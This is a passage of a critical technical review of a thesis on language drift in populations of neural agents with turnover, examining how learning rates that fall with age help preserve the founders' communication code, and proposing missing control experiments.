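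The design does not isolate this effect, because lifespan (N × k) increases with population size. Agents lived for 20 epochs in a population of two and for 160 in a population of 16. The five turnovers took 100 epochs for the pairs and 800 for the largest groups, so the largest groups had eight times as much training in which to drift. After 100 epochs, when a pair had replaced all its members five times, a group of 16 still included six founders. Smaller populations kept the code for more generations, but not necessarily for more epochs.

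The populations also trained for different lengths of time before turnover began, because it started only once accuracy reached 95%. That took about 70 epochs with two agents and about 290 with 16. The thesis does not report accuracy among living agents for this study, so it is unclear how well newcomers learned at each population size. In the rate study, accuracy was only 45–50% when agents lived for 20 epochs, although a pair may learn faster than a group of ten.

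A fairer comparison would keep N × k constant. With k set to 80, 40, 20 and 10 for populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16, every agent would live for 160 epochs and every run would last 800.

Dziewoński's explanation is also doubtful in itself. A newcomer to a pair has to conform to its only partner, but that partner has nobody else to keep it to the old code. In Li and Bowling's experiment, the speaker had ten listeners that left one at a time, so it had little reason to change its language. Bodík found that words for very specific distances, which only four to six of the ten agents used, changed more often than other words. Both kinds of word belonged to the same population, so the agents' lifespans could not explain the difference. Bodík thought new words could spread more easily in a smaller group. But the words for very specific distances may also have come up less often, so this evidence is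 not conclusive either.

### Codes that survive turnover

Some artificial languages survive far more turnover than the Leiden codes did. In *Spontaneous Lexicon Change* (1998), Steels and Kaplan let 20 agents invent names for ten objects, then replaced one agent every 200 games. Communicative success dipped when newcomers arrived but quickly recovered. After five complete turnovers, as many as in the Leiden runs, the dominant word for every object was still the same.

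The words began to change only when Steels and Kaplan added transmission errors, which gave each letter of a word a small chance of mutating. Listeners also tolerated words slightly different from the ones they knew. In one run, the word for an object changed from "bagi" to "pagi", then to "kagi", "kugi" and finally "kugo". Newcomers who learned one of these variants first could help it spread.

Bodík showed that turnover can also change words without such errors, because newcomers sometimes invent their own. But this was rare when newcomers had enough time to learn. In a run of 5 million games, with one agent replaced every 2,000 games, the population turned over about 250 times, but the words for ten objects changed only 13 times. One change took more than 120,000 games, or six turnovers. Without turnover, no words changed.

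The difference is probably due in part to how the agents store words. In Steels and Kaplan's model, a successful game strengthens the word used and weakens competing words, so one word soon becomes dominant and remains so. Each word also has its own entry, so learning a new one need not change the others. In a neural network, all messages depend on the same parameters, so an update that helps a newcomer understand one message can alter many others.

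Bodík also noticed that only young agents adopted new words, since an old agent's established word was hard to displace. Old agents in the Leiden turnover experiment were not protected from new words in this way, because their learning rate stayed the same until they were replaced.

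## Letting learning slow with age in a neural population

In the last of the Leiden experiments, Dziewoński compared agents whose learning rate fell with age to agents whose rate stayed constant. After four complete turnovers, the population whose learning slowed and its founders could still understand each other in most rounds, while the other populations had lost nearly all of the founders' code. The effect is large, but the experiment does not establish what caused it.

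### How plasticity falls with age

The program first converts an agent's age a, counted in epochs, into a fraction of a maximum age:

ā = a / (a_max − 1)

The maximum is 100 epochs, the same as the agents' lifespan. Plasticity p then falls from about 1 to about 0 along one of two curves:

sigmoid: p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(ā − μ)))

linear: p = 1 − ā, but never below 0

In the sigmoid, μ is the point in life at which plasticity has fallen to one half, and β sets how sharply it falls there. Plasticity in turn sets both the learning rate η and the temperature τ of the Gumbel-softmax:

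η = 0.001 + 0.024 × p

τ = 0.5 + 4.5 × p

A newborn agent starts with a learning rate of 0.025 and a temperature of 5.0. On the linear curve, these fall to about 0.013 and 2.7 by age 50, and to 0.003 and 0.9 by age 90.

Dziewoński calls the sigmoid the primary function but gives no values for β and μ. The table shows how much these values matter. Its two sigmoid columns use a steepness of 10, chosen here only for illustration.

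| | Linear | Sigmoid, μ = 0.5 | Sigmoid, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at age 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Learning rate at age 50 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Learning rate at age 90 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average over a lifetime | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Share of life spent below 0.003 | 9% | 27% | 56% |

The last row uses 0.003 because that is the learning rate of the comparison population without ageing. At any moment, only about one agent in ten learns more slowly than this on the linear curve, but more than half do with an early midpoint. It is therefore unclear how many slow old agents the ageing population contained, though it should be possible to find out from the public code.

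### The four populations

| Population | Learning rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Adults | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Children | 0.025 | 5.0 |
| Age-based | 0.025 falling to 0.001 | 5.0 falling to 0.5 |

Each population had ten agents and lost its oldest member every ten epochs. A run lasted 400 epochs, so 40 agents died and the whole population was replaced four times. All populations started from the same saved founders, who had already learned a code under the baseline settings. In the age-based population, the founders began as adults, so the first newcomer joined nine slow learners. This population had its full mix of ages only after 100 epochs, when the last founder had died.

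The baseline's learning rate is uncertain. Dziewoński lists it as 0.003 and describes the baseline as a repeat of one of the earlier turnover populations, but elsewhere the thesis gives 0.001 as the rate for all experiments. If the baseline used 0.001, it differed from the adults only in temperature.

### How much of the founders' code survived

| Measure | Baseline | Adults | Children | Age-based |
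|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among the living | 82.2% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with the founders | 29.0% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Accuracy with the founders, corrected for guessing | 15% | 7% | 16% | 53% |
| Accuracy with the previous generation | 78.9% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Similarity among the living | 0.705 | 0.601 | 0.615 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to the founders' messages | 0.134 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.309 |

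The corrected row assumes that a listener either understands a message or guesses among the six candidates:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

Dziewoński reports that ageing raised accuracy with the founders by 109% over the baseline of 29%. Guessing alone would give more than half of that 29%, and after correcting for this, the ageing population scores about 3.6 times as high as the baseline.

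Each population was run only three times, but the two populations' scores differ by 0.32 and each varied by only about 0.02 between runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the runs may not be fully independent, because the description suggests that they all started from the same saved founders. If so, the experiment tested only one original code.

Ageing slowed the drift without stopping it. Accuracy with the previous generation averaged 88.3%, or 86% after correction. Keeping 86% at each of four turnovers would leave 55%, close to the 53% that the ageing population actually shared with its founders. At that rate, eight turnovers would leave less than a third. Accuracy between successive generations stayed between 80% and 90% at every step, including those after the founders had died, so the benefit did not depend only on the founders having started as adults.

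The wording of the messages survived less well than their intelligibility. Rita and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.09 between untrained speakers with the same vocabulary size and maximum message length. They computed it on randomly drawn messages, so it is only a rough baseline for these figures. By this baseline, the adults and children kept none of the founders' wording. The ageing population kept some, but its similarity to the founders was less than half the similarity among its living members.

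The thesis states that both the adults and the children did worse than the baseline on the measures that compare generations. This is true of the adults. The children's messages were less similar to the founders' than the baseline's were, but their accuracy with the founders was slightly higher, at 29.9% compared with 29.0%. I would not take either accuracy as evidence of much inheritance.

The children's accuracy among themselves fell to about 25% as soon as they began training at their new settings, so they had little of the old code to pass on. Some of their later success with the founders may be due to chance overlap between unrelated codes, and the same could be true of the baseline.

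### Steady teachers and quick pupils

Dziewoński explains the result much as Verhoef and de Boer explained theirs. Old agents barely change, so newcomers have a stable code to learn, and they learn fast enough to acquire it before they slow down. The adults' results fit both parts of this account. At first they preserved more of the founders' code than the baseline did, presumably because the slow founders kept it. They lost this lead as slow newcomers replaced the founders.

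As in the vowel model, slowing every agent equally does not have the same effect as ageing, because the effect depends on the ratio between the learning speeds of old and young. The agents use Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its own recent size, so the learning rate sets the length of a step almost directly. If a newborn with a learning rate of 0.025 and an older agent with a rate of 0.001 disagree about a message, and each moves in proportion to its rate, the older agent makes only 1/26 of the movement, or about 4%, instead of the half it would make if their rates were equal. Real networks do not move along a single line, but the calculation shows how two populations can reach the same level of agreement with different codes. Living agents understood each other about equally well in the ageing and baseline populations, at 82.3% and 82.2%, but the ageing population's code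 was much closer to the founders'.

If old agents were better teachers, it was because they changed less over time. Agreement among teachers can also help. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, newcomers needed fewer rounds to learn a code when the existing agents used the same words. But agreement cannot explain the advantage here, because similarity among living agents was almost identical in the ageing and baseline populations.

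### Whether the speed-ratio result carries over

Dziewoński compares young agents to the fast learners in Rita and colleagues' experiment, where codes were best when speakers learned much faster than listeners. But each Leiden agent uses the same learning rate for speaking and listening. Speakers as a group therefore learn at the same rate as listeners in all four populations, so the earlier result gives no reason to expect one population to do better than another.

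Individual pairs do learn at unequal speeds. When a newborn speaker is paired with the oldest listener, the speaker learns up to 25 times faster, which is the favourable direction in Rita and colleagues' experiment. When the same two agents swap roles, the listener is the faster learner, which is the unfavourable direction. The program draws speakers and listeners at random, so both cases are equally common.

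Pairing a young agent with an old one helps preserve an existing code, whichever of them speaks. A young speaker succeeds only with messages that the old listener already understands, so it has to adopt them. When the old agent speaks, its messages stay the same and the young listener learns to interpret them. Rita and colleagues found that speakers that learn slowly were harmful, but they studied populations that were still inventing their code.

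Rita and colleagues measured whether unequal learning speeds made codes more compositional. Dziewoński's program computes the same kind of compositionality scores, but the thesis does not report them for the ageing experiment. It is therefore unknown whether the surviving code was also more compositional, which might have made it easier to pass on.

### Whether newcomers simply train better

A falling learning rate helps many networks trained alone. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models under different learning-rate schedules. When each schedule used its best starting rate, lowering the rate linearly to zero worked better than the usual practice of lowering it to a tenth of its starting value. One model trained this way reached a lower loss than the same model trained on two and a half times as much text with the usual schedule.

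To explain why, they start from a known bound for simple problems with a constant learning rate:

expected distance from the best loss ≤ (1 − ηκ)ᵗ × D + η × σ²

Here D is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best ones, κ describes the curvature of the loss, t is the number of steps, and σ² is the noise in the gradients. A high learning rate shrinks the first term quickly, so the network soon leaves its random starting point. But it also enlarges the second term, because each noisy gradient moves the parameters further. A rate that starts high and ends low reduces both terms.

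This could account for the order of the four populations without any teachers or pupils. Adults would learn too slowly to leave their starting point, noise would disrupt what children learn, and agents with a falling rate would avoid both problems. Each newcomer with a falling rate would copy the code more accurately, so fewer errors would build up over the generations.

The accuracy among living agents counts against this as the main explanation. If a falling learning rate made agents better learners in general, they should have understood each other better than the baseline agents did, and they did not. The evidence is not decisive, because the average includes newborns, who understand almost nothing, and the thesis gives no separate figures for older agents. A simple test would train newcomers one at a time with frozen founders, some at a constant rate of 0.003 and others on the falling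 schedule. If both groups learned the founders' code equally well, the advantage of ageing would have to come from the older agents.

### Temperature and the size of the steps

Because learning rate and temperature fall together, the experiment cannot show which of them preserved the code. Dziewoński describes a high temperature as letting young agents explore more varied messages. With the Gumbel-softmax, it mainly blurs them. Take a speaker that gives one of the 20 symbols a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly. Leaving out the random noise, the symbol's weight in the message is as follows:

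| Temperature | Weight of the preferred symbol |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 99% |
| 1.0 | 90% |
| 5.0 | 13% |

In tests, the speaker sends its preferred symbol at full weight, so listeners in the children's population were tested on sharp messages after training on heavily blurred ones. This may partly explain why their accuracy collapsed while the similarity of their messages did not. The children may also have come to use only a few messages for everything, which would keep similarity high. The program records how many symbols agents use and how long their messages are, but the thesis does not give these figures for the ageing experiment.

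Temperature can also change what a code contains. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a speaker had to tell a listener an eight-digit binary number, some of which the listener already knew. Successful speakers sent little more than the missing information, and lower temperatures during training brought them closer to that minimum. Old Leiden agents might therefore preserve a code partly by keeping it simple. A low temperature was not enough on its own, since the adults had a low temperature throughout and still lost the code. Testing two more populations, one in which only the learning rate fell with age and one in which only the temperature did, would separate the effects of the two.

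The children's failure is also weaker evidence for the value of steady teachers than it seems. Their accuracy collapsed right after the founders switched to the new settings, ten epochs before the first death. The founders lost their shared code among themselves before any newcomer had to learn it, as one would expect if the learning steps were too large.

Rita and colleagues were wary of large steps and trained similar networks at a learning rate of 0.005, a fifth of the children's rate. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in much larger networks, language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. At the normal learning rate, one model's accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. At a tenth of that rate, it did not collapse at that point, but early progress was slower. A schedule that began at the normal rate and later lowered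 it in stages to a tenth kept the fast start and prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues link the instability to small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it, so the cause may not be the same as in Leiden. The result still shows that a step size that helps early in training can cause collapse later.

This would also explain why newborns in the ageing population could start at a learning rate of 0.025 without harm. They had no code to destroy, and their rate fell as they acquired one. The thesis justifies its settings on the grounds that relative speeds matter more than absolute ones, as Rita and colleagues found. But they varied how often agents learned, not the size of each learning step, so their finding does not show that a rate of 0.025 is safe.

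### The average rate and the mix of rates

The populations also differ in how fast their members learn on average. On the linear curve the average learning rate is about 0.013, more than four times the baseline's. The two averages would match only if newborns dropped from the highest rate to the lowest after about eight epochs. A uniform population at 0.006 or 0.013 might have done better than any of those tested, because it would have learned faster than the baseline with less risk of collapsing as the children did.

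The three uniform populations cover a 25-fold range of learning rates, and their accuracy with the founders stayed between 22.6% and 29.9%. A uniform population with a learning rate in between would need to reach 60% accuracy to match the ageing population. That seems unlikely, but the temperature also differed between these populations, so these results do not rule it out.

The most important missing comparison is a population with the same mix of learning rates, but with each agent's rate unrelated to its age. Unlike the other populations, the ageing population contained both fast and slow learners, and the slow ones were old. Either difference could have preserved the code. The vowel study of 2011 also lacked this comparison.

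*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* compares two populations with the same average learning rate in simulations of 2,500 agents. In one, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and the population ended in constant defection. In the other, agents had fixed rates spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, and the population ended in nearly optimal cooperation. A mix of learning rates can therefore transform a population's behaviour even when no agent's learning slows with age, although this may not hold for language.

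The adults' results suggest that a random mix of fast and slow learners would preserve less of the code than ageing does. Agents that were slow from birth would learn the code poorly and then retain what they had learned, including the errors. Fast agents would learn it but keep changing throughout their lives. A stricter test would reverse the schedule, so that agents started slow and sped up with age. Once the founders were gone, this population would have the same learning rates, and the same average at any moment, as one that slows with age, but the teachers would be learning faster than their pupils. If it lost the founders' code while the population that slows with age kept it, the cause would have to be the order in which agents are fast and slow.

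As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Leiden experiment. The closest recent work on neural languages, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, adds a single newcomer to a trained population but does not model continuous turnover or ageing.
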